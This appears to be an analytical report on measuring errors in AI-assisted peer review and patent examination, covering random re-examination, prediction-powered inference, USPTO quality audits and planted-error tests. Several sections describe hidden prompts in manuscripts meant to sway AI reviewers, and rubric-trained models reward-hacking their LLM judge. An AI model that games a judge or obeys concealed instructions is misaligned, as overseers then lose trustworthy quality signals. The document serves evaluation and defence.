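A gain of 0.45 points can matter a good deal near an acceptance threshold. Suppose an AI reviewer accepts every paper above a certain score, which lets through 30% of unsound papers and 90% of sound ones. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an extra 0.45 points raises the false acceptance rate from 30% to 41%. When 20% of submissions are unsound, the share of accepted papers that are unsound rises from 7.7% to 10.2% if only the unsound papers are rewritten, and to 9.8% if all papers are. A conference with a fixed number of places would accept the same papers as before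 if every score rose equally, but some papers gain more than others.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how presentation affects AI reviewers' scores, using 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR papers. Two LLMs altered six aspects of presentation, such as how boldly a paper claims novelty, in opposite directions, and five AI reviewers scored the results. On average, versions meant to sound stronger gained 0.16 points and their opposites lost 0.14. The size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depended on the reviewer. When all six aspects were changed at once, papers rewritten by one LLM gained substantially, while those rewritten by the other hardly gained.

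Low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high scores tended to fall. Some of this would happen without rewriting, because an unusually low score is partly due to bad luck, which is unlikely to recur in a second review.

The evidence is mixed on whether feedback from the reviewer makes rewriting more effective. Li and colleagues found that a second rewrite guided by a review was not consistently better than one without it. Wang and colleagues describe another experiment in which repeated rewriting in response to AI reviews raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, although the scientific evidence did not change. Reviewers sometimes dropped their criticism of limitations that were still there. In the example above, a gain of that size would double the false acceptance rate to 61%. The two experiments used different papers, reviewers and procedures, so the feedback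 may not explain the difference in their results.

### Whether clearer writing deserves a better score

Baumann and colleagues argue that automatic rewriting is aimed at the reviewer's preferences, adds no evidence, and may introduce errors for which the paper's authors are responsible. Rewriting also made the papers in their test more alike, which could discourage unusual ways of presenting ideas. They agree, however, that AI can make a paper more readable, and a clearer paper may deserve a higher score.

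Li and colleagues' results suggest that the reviewers rewarded persuasion more than clarity. Simpler and more elaborate language both changed the average score by less than 0.02 points, while more cautious claims about novelty, which are often more accurate, lowered it by 0.35. If the reviewers had mainly rewarded clarity, simpler language should have raised scores and more cautious claims should not have lowered them much, since a cautious claim can be just as clear as a bold one.

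The gain from explicitly pointing out a paper's contributions is easier to defend, because signposts help readers. It was 0.19 points, compared with 0.05 when the LLM wove the contributions into the narrative. A venue could score clarity separately, but this might not keep the effect out of the other scores, because the AI reviewers also changed their ratings of the papers' soundness or contribution.

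### Concealed instructions

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers with hidden instructions that people can't see. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found such instructions in 18 arXiv preprints in July 2025. The same searches found none on four other preprint servers. The 18 cases are a minimum, because authors can hide instructions in a confidential submission and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

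At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and also reviewed the papers, the organizers scanned the submissions for attempts to manipulate the reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the scan found such attempts in two of the 253 papers under review, or 0.8%. The conference accepted neither paper. The scan could have missed other attempts.

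Concealed instructions can strongly affect a vulnerable reviewer. Lin cites an experiment in which they raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. But Wang and colleagues report that some models resist them much better than others.

Venues treat concealed instructions much more severely than rewriting. ICML 2026 forbids them and rejects offending papers without review, and the statistics and machine-learning conference AISTATS treats instructions asking for a favourable review as misconduct. Some authors have defended their hidden instructions as traps for reviewers who break the rules against using AI. Lin finds this unconvincing, because a trap does not need to ask for praise. For example, the phrases that ICML's organizers hid in papers revealed AI use without favouring the author. Rewriting a paper to please an AI reviewer breaks no current conference policy, according to Baumann and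 colleagues, and authors can openly say that they used AI to improve their prose.

### Patent wording and search tools

Patent applicants have a different incentive. Because acceptance is the default, they can benefit when the search misses a damaging document.

The choice of words can affect what a search finds. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which earlier patents might call "inductive charging" or "resonant coupling". It notes that inventors may vary their terms deliberately to make an invention seem new. But unusual vocabulary does not prove intent, since patent attorneys sometimes invent terms because they don't know a field well (*Natural Language Processing in the Patent Domain*, 2024).

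Strategic wording is much older than AI. Crouch (2026) recalls in *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* that Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone application "Improvement in Telegraphy". The US government later alleged that he had deliberately kept its wording general and ambiguous.

AI search tools can match different wordings, but they still depend on the applicant's text. The US patent office's similarity search, which some examining groups must use, takes words and phrases from the applicant's description of the invention, according to National Law Review's *Patent Examiner AI Searches* (2025). The law firm OBWB says the tool ignores drawings. The firm advises applicants to describe them fully in words, which should make related documents easier to find.

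Applicants in the office's automated search pilot also saw a list of similar documents before examination. Foley & Lardner's *USPTO's AI Search Pilot May Reshape Patent Filing Strategy* (2026) suggests that early results could help applicants focus their claims on what is new. Applicants could also use the results to learn which wording keeps a damaging document off the list, but the pilot's fee and petition made repeated experiments expensive.

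There is no known measured case of applicants tailoring their drafts to a patent office's AI. The office could test how much rewording affects its search tool by describing the same inventions in several ways and counting how often the tool lists a document already known to defeat each claim. A good score on an existing benchmark would not be enough to show that the tool handles rewording well. Chikkamath and colleagues found that entrants in a patent office search contest could get extremely high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the contest's rules. The contest also treated documents as relevant if a model rated them as similar, although similar wording does not make a document legally relevant.

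### AI-written disclosures and negotiation between AI agents

Patent applicants must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A study by two Stanford professors and a former patent examiner, summarized by Stanford University, tested whether AI can write a convincing explanation of something nobody has built. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o and two specialist patent-drafting tools four fluid dynamics technologies, two real and two hypothetical.

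The AI tools' descriptions of the real technologies generally included enough detail to reproduce the invention, but contained some errors. None of the tools produced a workable description of the hypothetical technologies, though the text was still plausible. The researchers judged that the descriptions of both kinds would often satisfy examiners. However, they tested only four technologies, and the summary doesn't mention a trial with working examiners.

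Such descriptions could lead an examiner to grant a patent to someone who never made the invention work, and that patent could then block the person who does. They could also lead an examiner to refuse a real invention because an earlier AI-written document appears to describe it. The researchers propose that applicants should build some version of their invention before filing, or meet stricter disclosure requirements if the technology is unproven. They also recommend outside experts and better training for examiners, who tend to prioritize novelty and obviousness when time is short.

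*AI-to-AI Negotiation in Patent Prosecution* (2025), a forecast by the law firm Goodwin, describes a possible future in which an applicant's AI agent proposes narrower claims and an examiner's agent checks them against the prior art and the law. Narrower claims could fix some applications, but the applicant's agent could also search for wording that the examiner's agent fails to challenge. Goodwin says full AI-to-AI negotiation is not yet mainstream. It also warns that wealthy companies could flood the patent office with AI-written applications, and asks who would be accountable for errors.

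### Training finds what the judge rewards

Nobody has to intend to fool an AI reviewer for this problem to arise, because training on an LLM judge's scores reinforces whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + the judge's bias + random error.

Training can raise the score through either of the first two terms. If the judge overvalues tidy summaries, for example, the model may learn to add one to every answer whether or not it helps. AI developers call this reward hacking.

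*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to please its automated grader while being trained to answer medical questions. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on 1,000 separate health questions, using criteria written by physicians. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

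The stronger judge is also an AI and can make mistakes, but if it were simply stricter by a constant amount, its score would have risen along with the other judge's. Yang and colleagues also found that the model's answers became more repetitive and template-like, which supports their conclusion that quality fell.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with LLM judges that accepted certain kinds of worthless answer. Because the problems had known answers, they could use a hidden answer checker instead of a second AI judge to see what the models learned. In 12 of 36 runs, a worthless kind of answer that the judge accepted became more common. However, the models had first been trained to give such answers occasionally, and in the three runs without this preparation, the problem did not appear within 300 steps.

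Lyu and colleagues could predict which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model already gave each kind of worthless answer by the judge's false acceptance rate for that kind. Suppose a model gives 256 answers per training step. If 2% are of a kind the judge accepts 60% of the time, training rewards about three of them per step. If 0.2% are of a kind it accepts 90% of the time, training rewards about one every two steps. The first kind is the greater danger, even though the judge catches it more often. In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product, while the flaw with the highest false acceptance rate came first in only six.

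A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. In the study, a judge with 97.9% overall accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while a related judge with 93.3% overall accuracy was exploited in one. A rare mistake barely affects overall accuracy, but training can make that mistake common.

### How well the defences work

The simplest defence against concealed instructions is for the reviewer to treat everything in a submission as material to judge, not as instructions to follow. A venue can also compare the text a computer extracts from a paper with what a person sees on the page. Wang and colleagues report that such measures can block common attacks. They also describe a detection method that moved scores back towards their original level, but worked less well once attackers adapted to it. None of these defences helps against visible prose that merely sounds more impressive.

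Limiting how often authors can consult the reviewer makes trial and error harder. None of these studies tested a limit on its own, but the results suggest it would help only partly. Baumann and colleagues raised scores with a single rewrite, and authors can practise on another model. A limit should help more against the repeated rewriting that raised scores by 1.21 points.

Li and colleagues found that strict instructions lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make reviewers less sensitive to presentation.

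Changing the reviewer works somewhat better, at least in training. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the judge's criteria at each step, so the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria left out at each step | Medicine: highest score | Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | Science: highest score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
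|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Varying the criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak.

A better judge can help, but it can't make up for criteria that leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a weak and a strong training judge, using three leading AI models to check the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Yet AI judges working without the list of criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained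 model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less factually correct.

Fixing one known flaw may only lead models to exploit another. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of worthless answer, and the models exploited a different kind.

Checks that look beyond a submission's text are harder to influence through presentation. At Agents4Science, an automated tool searched the web for every cited reference and flagged at least one reference in about 56% of the papers. Better prose doesn't change whether a reference exists, although a failed search doesn't prove that the reference was invented.

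Reviewers can also go beyond the prose by checking whether a study's results can be reproduced, but this may still need people. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized study in which 103 teams assessed the reproducibility of research. Teams without AI scored 94%, AI-assisted teams scored 91%, and AI-led teams scored about 37%. Newer AI systems may do better.

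## Measuring errors by re-examining a random sample

A pipeline that approves work without checking it, or rewards submissions for their style, can still have good statistics. As earlier examples showed, the approval rate reveals little about accuracy, and fast decisions may come from efficient reviewing or from skipped checks. Appeals and complaints come mostly from submitters whose work was rejected, since submitters don't appeal acceptances. If an unsound item is accepted and nobody disputes it, the error is never recorded.

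### What disputed cases leave out

In the first section's example, a pipeline accepted 7,800 items, of which 600 (7.7%) were unsound. If users dispute 50 of the accepted items and 20 of those turn out to be unsound, those 20 are 40% of the disputed items and 0.3% of all accepted items, and neither figure is close to 7.7%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term verification bias for this problem, in which the way people choose cases to check distorts the result. It also works out what a partial check establishes if we assume nothing about the unchecked cases. In the example, the 7,750 undisputed items could all be sound or all unsound, so the defect rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.6%. A random sample narrows that range because the unchecked cases differ from the checked ones only by chance.

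### How to re-examine a sample

Random re-examination has four steps:

1. Draw cases at random from both the accepted and the refused work. The accepted cases are enough to estimate the defect rate, but the two error rates also require refused ones.
2. Hide the first decision and the reasons for it, because people tend to follow a verdict they have seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) lists this among its own weaknesses, since its labelling form showed people the AI judge's verdict.
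3. Give the re-examiner more time and better information than the first reviewer had, such as the submitter's data or a longer search.
4. Report an interval as well as a single figure.

Suppose the re-examiner checks 400 of the 7,800 accepted items and finds 31 unsound, then checks 220 of the 2,200 refused items and finds 80 sound. Scaling up these results gives about 600 unsound items among those accepted and 1,400 among those refused, so the false acceptance rate is 600/2,000, or 30%. About 800 of the 8,000 sound items were refused, so the false rejection rate is 10%.

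The usual 95% interval for a rate *p* in a sample of *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 31 errors in 400 cases, that is 7.75% ± 2.6 percentage points, so the error rate probably lies between 5.1% and 10.4%.

### How many cases to check

That formula fails when the sample contains no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that an error rate is below 1%, an organization therefore needs a sample of about 300 cases with no errors, or a larger sample if it finds any.

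| Unsound items found | Sample needed to show a defect rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A good pipeline can easily fail the strictest version of this test, which allows no unsound cases in the sample. If 0.5% of accepted work is unsound, a random sample of 300 accepted cases will be entirely sound only 22% of the time.

The required sample size barely depends on how many decisions the pipeline makes. Finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases is equally strong evidence of a low error rate whether the pipeline made ten thousand decisions or ten million, so re-examination remains practical even when AI multiplies the number of submissions. But estimating the error rate in each field requires a separate sample from each, and 300 cases will usually include no example of a flaw that affects one item in 10,000.

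These calculations also assume that the organization fixes the sample size in advance. If it instead checks the results as they come in and stops when they seem good enough, the true rate will fall outside the interval more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid however often the results are checked.

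### Checking risky cases more often

An organization can save effort by checking risky cases more often, as long as it weights the results afterwards. Suppose a pipeline has accepted 10,000 items and classed 1,000 of them as high risk, perhaps because two AI reviewers disagreed about them. If 30% of the high-risk items and 2% of the others are unsound, the overall defect rate is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

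If the re-examiner checks 300 items from each group, about 96 of the 600 will be unsound, or 16%. This is more than three times the true rate, because high-risk items make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the accepted work. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the accepted work, as in the formula above, gives the true rate of 4.8%.

| How to choose 600 cases | High-risk cases | Low-risk cases | Standard error of the estimate |
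|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all accepted work | About 60 | About 540 | 0.87 points |
| In proportion to each group's size | 60 | 540 | 0.80 points |
| Equal numbers | 300 | 300 | 0.77 points |
| Best split | 160 | 440 | 0.70 points |

The best split makes each group's sample proportional to the group's size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's defect rate. Without groups, an equally precise estimate would take about 930 cases. The organization doesn't know the groups' rates beforehand, so it has to estimate them from a small first sample.

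Checking equal numbers from each group works well here but can be a poor choice when there are many groups of very different sizes. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when they took equal numbers from each group and 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Ignoring the groups would have given a typical error of about 2.8 points, so taking equal numbers was worse than not grouping at all. The models' stated confidence was often wrong, but this didn't bias the estimates because confidence only determined the groups.

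Gao and colleagues give each case its own probability of a human check, based on how uncertain its outcome seems. A checked case that had a 50% chance of selection counts as two cases, and one that had a 5% chance counts as 20. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare AI answers, this method needed about 870 human judgements to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. Every case must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't reveal errors among low-risk items that nobody ever checks.

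### When the re-examiner makes mistakes

Careful re-examiners still make mistakes, and AI ones may make many. A re-examiner's sensitivity is the share of unsound items it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it clears. The observed rate of flags combines correct detections with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978:

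true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a re-examiner with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 11% of accepted papers. The true defect rate is then (0.11 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06/0.75, or 8%. About two in five of the flags are false alarms.

The formula also shows how misleading a raw approval rate can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers an LLM judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the same rates as the reviewer in the first section. The judge's approval rate overstates the share of correct answers when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is higher. When 40% of submissions were sound, the reviewer accepted 54%.

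The correction depends on accurate estimates of both rates that go into it. In the example, a specificity of 93% instead of 95% would lower the corrected defect rate from 8% to 5.5%, and a specificity of 97% would raise it to 10.4%. Estimating specificity to within two points takes about 460 items known to be sound. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one dataset from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes good work from bad, because the denominator is then small.

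Kim and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty when they used an AI classifier to search 65,704 pairs of criticisms for ones that made the same point. On labelled pairs, the classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and they let both rates vary when calculating their intervals. Such intervals can be very wide. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

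Correcting an AI judge's verdicts may take more human work than not using the judge. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 56 pairings of a model and a judge on each of two tests. The corrected judge needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample in six pairings on one test and in none on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly.

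The formula also fails if the re-examiner shares the first reviewer's mistakes. The unsound papers that were accepted are the ones the first reviewer missed, so a similar re-examiner will catch a smaller share of them than a general test suggests. Suppose its sensitivity is 80% in general but only 40% on these papers. If the true defect rate is 8%, it will flag 7.8% of accepted papers, and the formula will give an estimated defect rate of 3.7%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

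If the re-examiner flags no defects, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the re-examiner's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged no defects in a batch of work by AI agents handling transactions, although people confirmed 23.

### Combining AI verdicts with human checks

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. An AI judges all the cases, people judge a random sample, and the sample shows how far off the AI's average is. For a defect rate, the estimate is

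AI's rate on the cases people did not check − (AI's rate − people's rate, on the cases both checked).

Suppose a venue has accepted 10,500 papers and people re-examine 500 of them at random. The AI flags 12% of the other 10,000 as unsound. Among the 500, it flags 55 (11%), while people find 40 unsound (8%). The AI's rate is 3 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all accepted papers is 12% − 3% = 9%. The human checks alone would give 8%, but the AI flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample contained slightly fewer unsound papers.

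The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the AI–human differences / *n* + variance of the AI's verdicts / *N*),

where *n* is the number of cases that people checked and *N* is the number that only the AI judged. If 32 of the AI's 55 flags are correct, the AI has made 23 false alarms and missed 8 unsound papers. The differences then vary almost as much as the human verdicts themselves, so this AI barely improves the estimate.

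| Method | 95% margin | Human checks needed for this margin without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human checks alone | ±2.4 points | 500 |
| PPI | ±2.3 points | About 550 |
| PPI with the AI's weight tuned | ±1.8 points | About 840 |
| PPI with an AI that flags 95% of unsound papers and clears 99% of sound ones | ±1.1 points | About 2,200 |

The third row uses the method in *PPI++* (2023), which gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.54, and the estimate becomes 8.5%. But the weight is uncertain when there are few human labels, as Choi and colleagues point out.

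The estimate remains correct on average even if the AI misses the same kinds of errors as the first reviewer, because the people who check the sample can catch them. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor AI makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided the AI was not trained on the same human labels. Re-examining the sample does not reveal mistakes that the people share with the AI.

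Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts when people label a random sample. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the proportion of good work differs between the labelled cases and the rest, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A pipeline that can draw a fresh random sample from its own decisions should therefore use PPI. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the only human labels come from an earlier year or another source.

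### The patent office's quality reviews

The US patent office re-examines a random sample of its work. Each year, its Office of Patent Quality Assurance reviewed about 12,000 of the letters examiners sent to applicants, roughly 1% of the total, according to the Government Accountability Office. The patent office now says it aims for about 10,000. The sample includes both rejections and allowances, and a letter fails if it treats even one claim wrongly under any of four legal requirements.

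In fiscal year 2023, between 92% and 98% of letters met each of the four requirements, but only 84% met all of them. The office's annual performance report gives the separate figures, which can easily leave readers with too favourable an impression. With 12,000 reviews, the sampling error in the 84% figure is less than one percentage point, so a larger sample would add little. The main uncertainty is whether the reviews are right.

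The reviews differ from the ideal procedure because reviewers assess the examiner's letter, so they know the first decision, and because an earlier evaluation found that they had limited time. The 16% failure rate isn't the share of granted patents that are invalid, because it includes mistaken rejections and because the office can still correct a mistaken allowance before it issues the patent.

The US patent office often fails to correct errors that its quality reviewers find. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, in *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent...* (2025), looked at applications that build on an applicant's earlier ones. It drew a sample of 65 letters, stratified by type of error, from 2,938 in which the quality reviewers had found errors. Supervisors had not corrected the error in 23 of the 65 (35%, with a 90% interval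 from 26% to 45%). In 10 cases, the office had issued the patent even though its reviewers had found that the examiner should have made a rejection.

Reviews that find no error also get much less scrutiny. A supervisor must confirm every reported error, and the examiner's department can dispute it, but nobody had to check the 82% of reviews that found the letter compliant. GAO identified 41 reviews whose outcome managers later changed, 39 of them from a failure to a pass. Those 39 changes moved the overall rate by less than 0.1 points. The errors that reviewers missed could affect the rate far more, and the office had no reliable way to count them.

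The office's procedure for finding unusually lenient reviewers couldn't work, because it looked for error-finding rates more than three standard deviations below the average, and that threshold was below zero. It could not flag even a reviewer who found obviousness errors in 3 of 231 letters, about 1%, when the average was about 11%. The inspector general found that eight of 62 reviewers had significantly low rates in at least two of three years, and the office had audited none of them.

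The error rate also depends on which errors are counted. For these follow-on applications, it was about 17% without double patenting, where an applicant claims the same or an obviously similar invention twice, and about 25% with it. In separate reviews of allowances with many follow-on applications, the office found errors in 39%. That figure can't be applied to patents in general, because the office chose those cases for their risk and didn't weight the result.

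Supervisors' reviews of individual examiners are weaker still. Supervisors do not have to choose letters at random, and one examiner told GAO that they were allowed to choose which ones the supervisor reviewed. The error rate is also miscalculated, because it divides the errors found by all the letters the examiner wrote instead of the letters reviewed. An examiner who writes 140 letters a year and makes an error in all eight that the supervisor reviews has a 100% error rate among the reviewed letters, but gets a rate of 8/140, or 5.7%, which is low enough to pass.

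The USPTO agreed with all of GAO's and the inspector general's recommendations. In its April 2026 announcement about the backlog, it said it had exceeded all its compliance targets. When GAO examined those targets a year earlier, they covered each legal requirement separately, with no goal for meeting all four together. If reviewers still miss errors they aren't looking for, the office could meet its targets while the quality of its patents declines.

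### Two committees for the same papers

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as the conference's chairs, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the repeat, the committees did not know that another group had the same paper.

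| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| The committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if other committees had reviewed the submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become more arbitrary as the conference grew. The 2021 figures include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and count them as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have increased disagreement.

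These experiments measure how consistently committees decide, which doesn't show whether their decisions are correct. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would agree but not choose well. The second committee had no more time or information than the first, so its decision can't serve as the correct one. If each paper had a correct decision, exactly one committee would be wrong whenever they disagreed. The committees' average error rate in 2021 would then be at least 11.5%, half the disagreement rate, but it could be much higher if they often made the same mistake.

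Many of the disagreements probably had no correct answer. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews, 48% of responses described the paper as borderline, 45% stood by their own committee's decision and only 7% preferred the other's. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other had found what the organizers considered a fatal flaw. These four papers come closest to being measured false acceptances.

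### What later events reveal

Some errors are discovered years later, through a lawsuit, a retraction or another office's decision. These can rest on evidence that the first reviewer never had, but the cases that lead to them are not a random sample.

Fewer than 1% of US patents face a challenge at the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board. GAO reports that about a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their claims. As in court, the parties choose which patents to fight over, so the rate among other patents could be much lower. It could also be high among patents that nobody has a financial reason to challenge.

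The rules for challenges can also change the numbers. The share of challenges the board agreed to hear fell from about 65% in October 2024 to about 37% in February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Patents already in force can't have become that much sounder in sixteen months, so a change in how the office handles challenges is a more likely explanation. An analyst who measured patent quality by these challenges would see an improvement that may not exist.

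Decisions by foreign patent offices cover many more patents than lawsuits do, but only patents on inventions that their owners thought worth filing abroad. This selection matters less when it affects the groups being compared in the same way. Frakes and Wasserman made this kind of comparison when they used European and Japanese decisions to compare examiners' work before and after promotion.

Scientific papers have similar problems. A paper is retracted only if someone notices an error and a journal acts on it, so a field where researchers check work carefully can have more retractions than one where they don't. Almost every paper has a citation count, but citations measure influence more than soundness. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among 414 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2014, but higher scores did go with more citations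 among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers but not at picking the best ones. However, looking only at accepted papers weakens any correlation because their scores are closer together.

Later outcomes can also help test the re-examiners. The patent office could count how many of the patents the board invalidates had earlier passed the office's random quality review. If the reviews cover 1% of letters, they include about 3,650 of the 365,000 patents granted each year. Fewer than 1% of patents are challenged, and a third of those lose claims, so each year of grants would yield at most about a dozen cases, and a useful estimate would take a decade of records. The count would mainly measure how often reviewers missed prior art that the examiner had also missed, because the office found in an internal study that most challenges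 relied on documents the examiner had never seen.

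## Measuring misses with planted errors and reviewer agreement

Random re-examination counts only the errors that a re-examiner notices. For example, if a patent examiner and the expert who rechecks the patent both overlook the same document, the unsound patent passes twice. An organization can avoid this problem by planting errors, because it then knows what a reviewer should have found. Without planting errors, it can estimate misses from the overlap between two reviewers' findings or look for verdicts that contradict each other, but both methods reveal less when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

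### How a planted-error test works

A planted-error test has five steps:

1. Choose kinds of error that matter to the pipeline. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted contradictions in research papers, such as an abstract that reports a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results report 2.25.
2. Insert each error into a submission that experts consider sound, and check that the change really makes it unsound.
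3. Mix the altered submissions with unaltered ones, so that a reviewer who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score.
4. Give the reviewer its usual instructions, without mentioning the test.
5. Count how many altered submissions the reviewer accepts and how many clean ones it refuses.

Hints in the prompt can make an error-detection test misleading. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 how many errors a text contained raised its error-counting score from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but a measure of how well its corrections matched the right ones stayed at 0.20.

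If the reviewer accepts 45 of 300 altered submissions, its false acceptance rate for those errors is 15%, give or take 4 percentage points. The organization gets this figure within days, without waiting for a product to fail or a patent to reach court. Most published tests count how many errors a reviewer detects, not how many flawed submissions it accepts. Its false acceptance rate can be higher than the share of errors it misses, because it may detect an error and still accept the submission.

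The result also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a reviewer accepts 10% of submissions with a wrong number and 60% of those with a missing method. A test with equal numbers of each gives a false acceptance rate of 35%. If four in five unsound submissions in the real pipeline have a missing method, the true rate is 50%. An organization should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error, and combine the rates only if it knows how common each kind is.

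### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Two benchmarks from November 2026 tested AI reviewers with planted errors in scientific papers. For the first, Litvak listed 62 kinds of error that occur in experimental psychology and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. The AI models found almost all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as changing it. For example, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

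| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | Subscription |
| All systems together | 93 | – | – |

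All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, along with its details of pre-registration (a public plan that researchers file before a study). Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. But a missing disclosure doesn't make a result wrong, so whether accepting such a paper is a false acceptance depends on the journal's reporting rules.

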